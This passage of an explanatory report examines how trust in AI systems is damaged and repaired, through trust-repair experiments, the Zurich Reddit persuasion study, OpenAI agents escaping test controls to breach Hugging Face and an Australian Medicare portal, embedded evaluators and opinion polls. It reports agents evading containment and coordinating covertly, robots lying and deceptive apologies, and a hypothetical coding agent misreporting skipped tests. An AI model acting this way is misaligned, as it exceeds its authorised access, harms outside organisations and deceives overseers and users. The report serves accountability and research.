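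The evacuation result may not conflict with the LEGO experiment, since an early warning about a misplaced brick and a message during an evacuation both arrive when the person can use them. But the evacuation result is troubling because someone choosing an exit has no time to check whether the robot's navigation has improved since it last misled them. If repair works best at that moment, it may persuade people when they are least able to check it.

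### The same explosion, explained as an error or a choice

Systems can also harm people's interests by making choices those people would not have made. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) used a computer game to compare such choices with errors. Forty-four students went on two virtual military missions to look for enemy troops, each time following a partner that could detect explosives. Half had a human partner and half had a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

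Partway through each mission, a device exploded harmlessly a few metres ahead of the student. On one mission, the partner later said that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was "too weak to detect the explosive". On the other, it later said that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger. Half the students heard about the sensor error first, and the other half heard about the choice of route first.

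The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The averages here combine ratings of human and robot partners.

| Rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
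| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner's perceived ability partly recovered whether it described an error or a choice. Its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels when it described an error, but when it described a choice, integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further. Students also liked the partner less after hearing about the choice. Their willingness to take it on another mission did not clearly differ between the two explanations.

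The drop in perceived benevolence is reasonable, because the students had just learned that the partner would put the mission's speed ahead of their safety. Without the explanation, they might have blamed the explosion on bad luck. Kox and colleagues point out that trust should sometimes fall when people learn more about a partner's priorities. They also note that an AI agent's priorities reflect those of its developers, so users may learn as much about the company as about the machine from such an explanation.

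The recovery in perceived ability is harder to justify, because the partner had told the students that its sensor was too weak for the job, and it still had the same sensor. Kox and colleagues had expected this explanation to repair perceived ability less well than it did. They suggest that the admission of fault worked like an apology, or that students blamed the sensor and kept their confidence in the partner. One student with a robot partner wrote that it "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". But someone walking through a minefield depends on the sensor as well as the decisions based on it, just as a user still gets the wrong answer when a chatbot reads the wrong file and summarises it well.

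Some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time rather than the explanation. The explosion was startling, and some of the harsh ratings just after it might have softened within a few minutes anyway. Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the partner had said nothing. Time alone doesn't explain why the two explanations had different effects, since the same amount of time passed in both missions.

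Earlier research had suggested that people judge machines by results and other people by their intentions, so Kox and colleagues expected students to find the robot's errors and the human's choices hardest to forgive. They found no difference between the two kinds of partner. With 22 students in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference. Both partners were also game characters that students could hear but not answer, which may have made the human partner seem much like a robot.

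The explosion was the same on both missions, and only the partner's explanation differed. Students could not tell whether its sensor had really failed. A developer that wanted to recover as much trust as possible would therefore do best to have the system blame a sensor, whatever the cause. Similarly, a coding agent that skipped its tests to finish sooner could report that the tests had failed to run, and its user would probably think better of it than if it had admitted skipping them.

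### Apologising for a lie

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a robot that lied, whereas Kox's partner had only put speed first without saying so. In an online assisted-driving task, 341 participants had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to drive slowly. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police.

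The robot then gave one of five responses. Three admitted the deception, one with a plain apology, one with an emotional plea for forgiveness and one with an explanation that the robot had wanted to stop an upset driver from speeding. The fourth was an apology with no admission, and the fifth contained neither.

None of the apologies fully restored trust. A bare "I'm sorry" that did not mention deception was the most effective. The researchers found this troubling, because people tend to assume that false information from a robot is a malfunction, and an apology that admits nothing leaves that assumption in place. When the robot told people that it had lied, explaining why worked best.

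We might expect the first result from the experiment by Kox and colleagues, where people forgave an error more fully than a choice. A vague apology lets the listener assume the cause was an error. In effect, the robot repaired trust by continuing to deceive. Developers who test which apology users respond to best could end up choosing this one without intending to mislead anyone.

The second result may not apply to less well-meaning lies. This robot could say that it had lied for the driver's safety. Many readers in Rosero and colleagues' experiment accepted a care robot's lie for a similar reason, because it spared a widow distress. A travel assistant that had steered a customer towards more expensive flights would have no such excuse, and a truthful explanation might lower trust further. The participants also made only one simulated journey, with nobody's life at risk, so the experiment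 does not show how an apology would affect someone who had relied on an assistant for months.

In both this experiment and the money game, trust did not fully recover when people knew about the lie. The results for apologies differed, perhaps because the driving experiment measured what people thought of the robot, while the money game measured whether they would hand over their cash again. It is much easier to think a little better of someone who has apologized than to give them $6.

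### Restoring trust to the right systems

Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, argues that people working with AI should aim for calibrated trust, which may be lower than the trust they started with. She gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator, who trusted the car too much, was watching a television programme. By this standard, an experiment has to show who regained trust and whether the system deserved it, not just that average trust rose.

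Suppose an assistant has made a serious mistake and its developer has tried to fix it. The fix worked for half the users, whose copies are now right 95% of the time, but the other half have copies that are right 60% of the time. Users are right 75% of the time on their own, and after the mistake they all follow the assistant in half of their decisions. An apology then raises the share of decisions in which users follow the assistant to 80%. A different repair, such as showing each user how their own copy performs on recent work with known answers, raises that share to 80% for the good copies and lowers it to 20% for the bad ones. These figures are all invented for illustration.

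| | Right decisions, fixed copy | Right decisions, unfixed copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 85% | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| After the apology | 91% | 63% | 77% |
| After showing recent results | 91% | 72% | 81.5% |

The apology raises reliance by 30 points but barely improves decisions, because users of the fixed copies gain about as much as the others lose. Showing people the results improves decisions much more, although average reliance stays at 50%. Researchers who measured only reliance would therefore judge the apology a great success and conclude that showing the results repaired nothing.

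The apology persuades both groups equally, so it is no evidence that the assistant is safe. Even a repair that helps people on average may help only because most of the systems in the study happened to deserve more trust.

None of the experiments here included both a system that had improved and one that had only said it would. In the money game the partner always reformed, so anyone who stayed suspicious earned less than they could have. People who had been lied to and then received no message averaged $7.04 a round in rounds 3 to 6, when they could have earned $9 by trusting every time. In the warehouse the robot never improved, so suspicion was the right response. Renewed trust can therefore be called a success in the money game but not in the warehouse.

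The money game does at least allow a comparison between words and demonstrated improvement. Passing the $6 was worth the risk only if the chance of getting $9 back, and not nothing, was better than two in three. Consider a cautious player who starts with no idea how often the partner will be fair, treats every rate as equally likely and counts all rounds alike. After two rounds of cheating, this player should put the chance of fair treatment at one in four. Four fair returns raise it to five in eight, which is still too low:

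(4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.625

It takes a fifth fair return to reach two in three, and by then the game is over. By this reckoning, the people who went on keeping their money were not being unforgiving. Most people whom the partner had only cheated regained trust sooner, and they may also have been reasonable, because the partner's behaviour had plainly changed after round 2 and the later rounds were a better guide. Neither group could tell whether the partner had changed for good or was building up trust in order to cheat them again.

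Before the seventh round, the researchers announced that it would be the last, so the partner could no longer benefit in later rounds from playing fair. Players passed their money significantly less often than in the round before, although they had just seen four fair returns in a row. Some of them must have been relying on the partner's self-interest more than on any change of character. An AI system that behaves well while it detects monitoring puts its users in a similar position, except that nobody tells them when the monitoring has stopped.

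## How developers responded when covert AI behaviour came to light

In the experiments on trust repair, researchers decided when people would learn of a violation and what they would hear afterwards. Outside the laboratory, the people responsible for the AI system usually make those decisions, and they have an interest in the result. Public records document a few cases from the concealment to the attempted repair. In one, university researchers hid their use of AI from a discussion forum. In two others, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems.

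### AI commenters on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the accounts posed as a rape victim, a Black man and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history, so that the first could tailor its argument.

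The researchers chose this concealment, and the AI carried it out. In their instructions, they falsely told the model that the forum's users had given informed consent.

Nobody on the forum seems to have noticed that some accounts were run by AI. The researchers contacted the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told users in a post in late April 2025. By then, users had awarded the AI accounts 137 "deltas", the forum's mark for a comment that has changed someone's view. Some of those users had been persuaded partly by invented personal experiences.

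Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reproduces the researchers' apology for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They maintained that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", and said they had checked every comment for harm. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Its ethics committee recommended closer review of such studies and better coordination with online communities. Reddit prepared formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

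The apology gave the forum little reason to trust the researchers again, because someone who intended to do the same thing again could have written it. It also addressed the broken rule more than the false identities that many people objected to. Giving up publication was a sacrifice, so it is better evidence that the researchers had changed their minds. But they gave it up after a public backlash, so the decision is a poor guide to what they would do if they expected nobody to find out.

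The moderators called the manipulation of members "a line we cannot accept being crossed", but said they were still happy to help researchers who asked first. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, was more worried about trust between members. She asked whether people would still believe they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

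Readers of Retraction Watch disagreed about whether that trust had been sensible. One wrote that they would stop letting strangers online change their mind if AI comments became common. Another thought the experiment had only broken a trust that was already misplaced. The second reader has a point, because members had evidently been unable to recognise AI comments for months, and more caution towards anonymous life stories would make their trust better calibrated. But none of the repairs helps members tell a person from an AI account. The warning and the abandoned paper only address the Zurich researchers, and members also have to worry about others who might do the same without telling the moderators.

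The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, many from people who wrote because they were angry. The comments are evidence of how strongly some members felt, but they do not show how far trust fell across the forum or whether it has recovered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

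Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The conduct was still covert, because the agents organised it on a secret message board that OpenAI had not provided for that purpose.

OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company realised this only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation and learned that they had already been revoked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. This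 behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, about a week after the main events, under the headline *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The headline left out that one partner's models had attacked the other. The text and its later updates gave more detail, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done.

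OpenAI (2026) published the fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report with a plan of action. The company promised stronger network protections for research, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents. It also argued that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may reassure customers, but it also means that OpenAI was not relying on a useful check where it ran its least-tested models.

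CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the break-in as much an alignment failure as a security failure. In the minefield game that Kox and colleagues studied, people forgave a faulty sensor more readily than a bad choice, so OpenAI might have recovered more trust by blaming a leaky test environment. Admitting an alignment failure hurt the company's interests, which makes the admission more credible than that excuse would have been.

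On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry therefore excluded the weeks of missed warnings, the period that bears most directly on whether the company had been careful.

The investigators also had little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Like Sumner's review of the Bun code, the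 inquiry thus used AI systems that nobody could fully check to help examine other such systems. METR and Redwood disclosed this weakness, so readers could allow for it. Their report still gave the public an account from people with less reason to protect OpenAI, which the company's own report could not.

OpenAI also stopped some of its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for the latest models it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI restarted that run two days after it published the technical report.

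Nobody has published a measure of how much Hugging Face trusted OpenAI before or after these steps. The two companies worked together on the response, but Hugging Face had good reason to cooperate even without trust, because OpenAI held the agents' records. Public officials remained suspicious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

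### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare statistics website and read files that were not public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament in November.

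| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | Staff brief the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
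| 19 September | Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach itself, in a review of past agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the Australians might never have found out without OpenAI's email. An agent's action can go unnoticed even if the agent does not hide it. Nobody caught this one for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then did not tell the people affected for at least 29 more.

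The company sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The company reported a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had used to read program files and settings, and said it had no evidence that the model had seen patient records. Services Australia then checked this account against its own logs, also found no evidence of access to patient records, and rated the impact as low.

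The Australian government, like OpenAI, had an interest in controlling the news. A senior official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent, and staff in the minister's office worried that the company might announce it first. The Prime Minister told the public about the breach in late September.

Kwon began his evidence on 6 October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people". He called OpenAI's response "not good enough". In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explains that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, and had since learned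 it was better to tell them early with partial information.

This explanation treats the breach as an accident and the silence as a well-meant choice. That is plausible, because a company that reports an incident too early may get it wrong and cause needless alarm. But OpenAI could have offered in August to brief the agency and supply evidence, as it later did by email. The agency could then have closed the weakness a month sooner, even if OpenAI still had more to learn about the agent.

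Along with the apology, OpenAI promised to notify those affected immediately, monitor training more closely, and review its agents' activity as far back as November 2025. It said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon added that the company now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power for alignment, and that it would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

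OpenAI knew for at least 29 of the 83 days, so prompt notification would have shortened the delay by about a third or more. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing the incident, which only better monitoring can fix. Outsiders can check the promise to notify more easily than they can check monitoring. To see whether OpenAI keeps its word in the next incident, they need to know when it found the incident and when it told those affected. A reporting law could give a regulator the power to demand those dates.

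The government set up a taskforce, began a review of its own systems and considered whether the agent's actions had broken the law. It also has more reason to pass AI safety legislation in 2027. These are sensible precautions whether officials distrust OpenAI or simply know more about what AI agents can do. The Straits Times cites an opinion poll in which far more Australians saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity, but the poll took place in August, before the breach became public.

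### Pauses and withheld releases

Pausing training makes a model safer only if the developer changes something before restarting. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run again got past the limits on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

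The new incident suggests that the August pause had not fixed the models' behaviour, but OpenAI's monitoring may have improved. The company caught and disclosed this incident within days, whereas it took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and did not detect the Hugging Face break-in in time to stop it. This is weak evidence, because the comparison leaves out any incidents that OpenAI has still not noticed.

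The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) thinks OpenAI's nonprofit parent should answer for several decisions, including how quickly employees resumed training and testing the same models after a partial fix. The group's account suggests that OpenAI had found models cooperating to escape confinement before the Hugging Face attack and had let them continue too soon, in which case the company had already learned that a short interruption achieves little.

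OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a weak condition because OpenAI loses money during the pause and also judges whether the condition has been met. A restart would be more informative if OpenAI named in advance the tests that the safeguards had to pass and let someone else confirm the results.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, was more costly. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A developer willing to release a model regardless of its test results would have been much less likely to give up that revenue, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI acts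 on bad results. It is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because by late September the company was also under intense political scrutiny. A developer that withheld a model mainly for fear of lawsuits might behave differently once public attention moved on.

Withholding a release keeps a risky model away from customers, but it does not protect outside organisations from agents that a developer runs internally. The agents that entered the Hugging Face and Medicare systems were internal ones that no customer had used, so the organisations they affected would have been no safer if OpenAI had never released either model. Those organisations needed limits on what models can reach during training and testing, which OpenAI promised in its August plan.

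### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". These evaluators could see a model during training, read internal records and question staff. Outside testers cannot do this, and a model that detects a test may pass it even if it is untrustworthy.

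Anthropic acted first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models with access "comparable to an employee's". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic argues that the evaluators will make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. It admits that nobody has yet settled what the evaluators should see or how they should report.

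Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* says Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding in the long term, but considers the work too urgent to wait. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems to fail that condition because of its existing partnership with Anthropic, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes.

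METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed letting it take part using its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research, METR and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce test how models behave, while Goodfire studies the models' internal activity.

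| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
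| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access, and can ask it to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A board committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation will receive the full report.

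The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because internal models caused the incidents that led to the pledge. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on anything Transluce finds about these models. Apollo's work covers internal use directly, so it may fill part of this gap.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo particularly stresses its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

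Many researchers thought these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has a list of approved staff, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly.

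Some employees may already be wary. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with independent safety groups. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious with the new assessors, who depend on candid answers.

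In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors and considers the pilots worthwhile. He also objects that none of the four assessments will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. If he is right, they will not cover the failing OpenAI conceded in Australia, which was its slowness to tell those affected.

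OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is opening "some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason for limits, since an evaluator who works inside several AI companies could carry one company's secrets to another. That concern can justify screening staff and protecting source code, but it less clearly justifies limiting an assessor's conversations with employees who want to raise a safety problem.

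In an earlier exercise of this kind, in July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed these in its main safeguards, but neither group has verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

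Two people found faults in three weeks that the company had missed, which is a good reason to let more outsiders in. But the exercise was only half finished as a basis for public trust, because people outside OpenAI know that its monitoring had serious gaps and have only the company's word that it closed them. Transluce planned to begin its six weeks in early December, so it cannot report its findings before 2027.

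### Why the cases cannot show which repair worked

Within about four months of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI apologised, paused training, withheld a model, expanded its monitoring and invited assessors in. Because these steps came so close together, and California's lawsuit and new incidents came in the same months, nobody could say which step was responsible for any change in trust in the company. The experiments on trust repair avoided this problem by giving similar people different responses to the same violation, but OpenAI's case had no such comparison groups.

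It is also unclear whose trust researchers should measure. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had chosen to depend on the agents that entered their systems, and the Reddit users did not know they were dealing with AI. All three were vulnerable without having trusted anyone to control the AI systems involved. OpenAI's customers had chosen to rely on the company, but most lost nothing in the break-ins. A programmer might reasonably keep using OpenAI's coding agent while a government department refused to give the company access to its data.

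The number of reported incidents is not a reliable measure of how often AI systems misbehave, because better monitoring uncovers more incidents, as it did with the Medicare breach. Suppose a developer's agents cause 40 incidents in three months and it detects a fifth of them, so it reports eight. It then improves both its models and its monitoring. In the next three months there are only 20 incidents, but it detects four-fifths of them and reports 16. The reported number has doubled even though the actual number has halved. A low number may likewise mean that there were few incidents or that the developer missed many of them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

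Researchers may still be able to make useful comparisons among the more than 100 organisations OpenAI has notified, because it probably told some of them much sooner after discovery than others. They could ask each organisation how willing it is to let AI agents use its services, and check whether those told after a longer delay are more reluctant. They would need to account for how serious each incident was, because OpenAI may have reported the worst ones faster.

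## What surveys show about trust and use

Opinion polls reach people whom experiments and company records miss, including those who have never used an AI system. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen American adults and repeated several questions from April 2025. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that many more respondents had used AI for research than in 2025, but answers about how much of the time people think they "can trust the information generated by AI" hardly changed.

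| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Can trust AI information almost all or most of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Can trust it only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Can trust it hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

The poll could have missed a small change in trust. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4 points.

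The rise in use is also uncertain. More Americans have tried AI, but they may not be using it more often. Quinnipiac counted people who had tried AI once the same as daily users. It also changed the list of activities between the two polls, and the share of people who gave no answer fell from 11% to 4%. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked roughly 1,300 Americans how often they used AI, the share answering "almost every day" fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July. Students may use AI less in summer, but the figure also fell among people aged 65 and over, from 17% to 11%.

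Among American adults, 51% have used AI for research but only 21% trust its information most of the time, so at least 30% have used it for research without that level of trust. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls this a striking contradiction. A comment in the release for the earlier poll (Quinnipiac University, 2025) described the low trust as reassuring. That view seems closer to the truth, because someone who thinks AI is right only some of the time can still benefit from it if they check its answers.

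### Why people use AI they do not trust

Suppose a person expects an AI's answer to be right half the time. Finding the answer without AI takes 20 minutes, and checking the AI's answer takes 5. If they ask the AI first and search only when its answer is wrong, they spend 15 minutes on average (5 plus half of 20). If checking took 15 minutes, they would spend 25 on average, so it would be faster not to use the AI.

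People can also skip checking when little depends on the answer. The most common use in the Quinnipiac poll was researching topics people were curious about, where a mistake often does no harm. Low stakes cannot explain why 20% had used AI for medical advice, which is also hard to check. Some of these people may have had no good alternative, like the student who asked AI for help with maths at two in the morning. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a report by the consultancy EY, finds that people are starting to use AI for higher-stakes decisions about health, finance and transport. If that continues, low stakes will explain less of the gap between trust and use.

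Whether people use AI at work may depend more on their job than on how much they trust it. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 50% of employed graduates in the Quinnipiac poll used AI at work, compared with 22% of workers without a degree. But similar shares of graduates (22%) and other adults (19%) trusted AI information most or almost all of the time. Graduates more often do office work that AI can help with, and their employers may expect them to use it. Trust may still play a part, since 32% of people without a degree said they could hardly ever trust AI, compared with 19% of graduates.

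### Opinions about AI and reliance on one tool

People answering a general question about AI have to combine their views of chatbots, fake videos, job losses and much else. Their answers change when the question is more specific. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. In a survey that began on 31 March, YouGov (2026) found that 32% trusted AI that much to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones.

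People can also trust AI's answers while fearing its effects. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% against 31%). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans are worried about AI, as are 48% of daily users.

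A programmer who tells a pollster that they distrust AI may still rely heavily on one coding agent whose work they can test and undo. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, what developers accepted did not reflect the distrust that developers report in surveys. YouGov found in December 2025 that 68% of Americans would not let AI act without specific approval, but many Claude Code users have turned that safeguard off. Programmers are not typical of the public, but the situations also differ. Someone asked about an unnamed AI may imagine it emptying their bank account rather than editing a file they have backed up.

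Even a question about one tool may measure something besides trust. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of low trust. But someone who fully trusted the AI's accuracy could still want a human too, because each may catch mistakes the other misses.

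### Outputs, companies and leaders

Quinnipiac also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47% in a year, while 5% said yes in both years. Trust in AI's information stayed level over the same period. The question about interests is about benevolence and the one about information is mostly about ability, so a poll that asked only about "trust in AI" could have missed the change.

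Other polls ask about trust in companies, but not always the same kinds of companies. Gallup asks about any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far less popular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that the share was three in five. Disliking a company is not the same as distrusting it, though Hale's headline pairs the two. A customer may object to how a firm treats its staff and still expect its product to work. Morning Consult's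 *AI Trust Report 2026* found that Americans' most positive associations with AI companies were access to information and scientific research, which are about what the products can do.

Edelman, a public relations firm, has asked about trust in AI companies for longer. *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board*, a post on the blog Stare Into The Lights My Pretties, reports Edelman's figures from early 2024. Over five years, trust had fallen from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Democrats were then more trusting than Republicans (38% against 24%). By 2026, Republicans were the most trusting group in both the Gallup and YouGov polls. The questions differ, but the reversal suggests that people's answers reflect politics as well as what AI companies have done.

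Company leaders tend to get worse ratings than their companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. More voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably than unfavourably, by an average of 20 points, but all eight executives in the survey had negative net ratings. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was at −3, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at −33 and OpenAI's Sam Altman at −51. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it benefits when they worry about these ratings.

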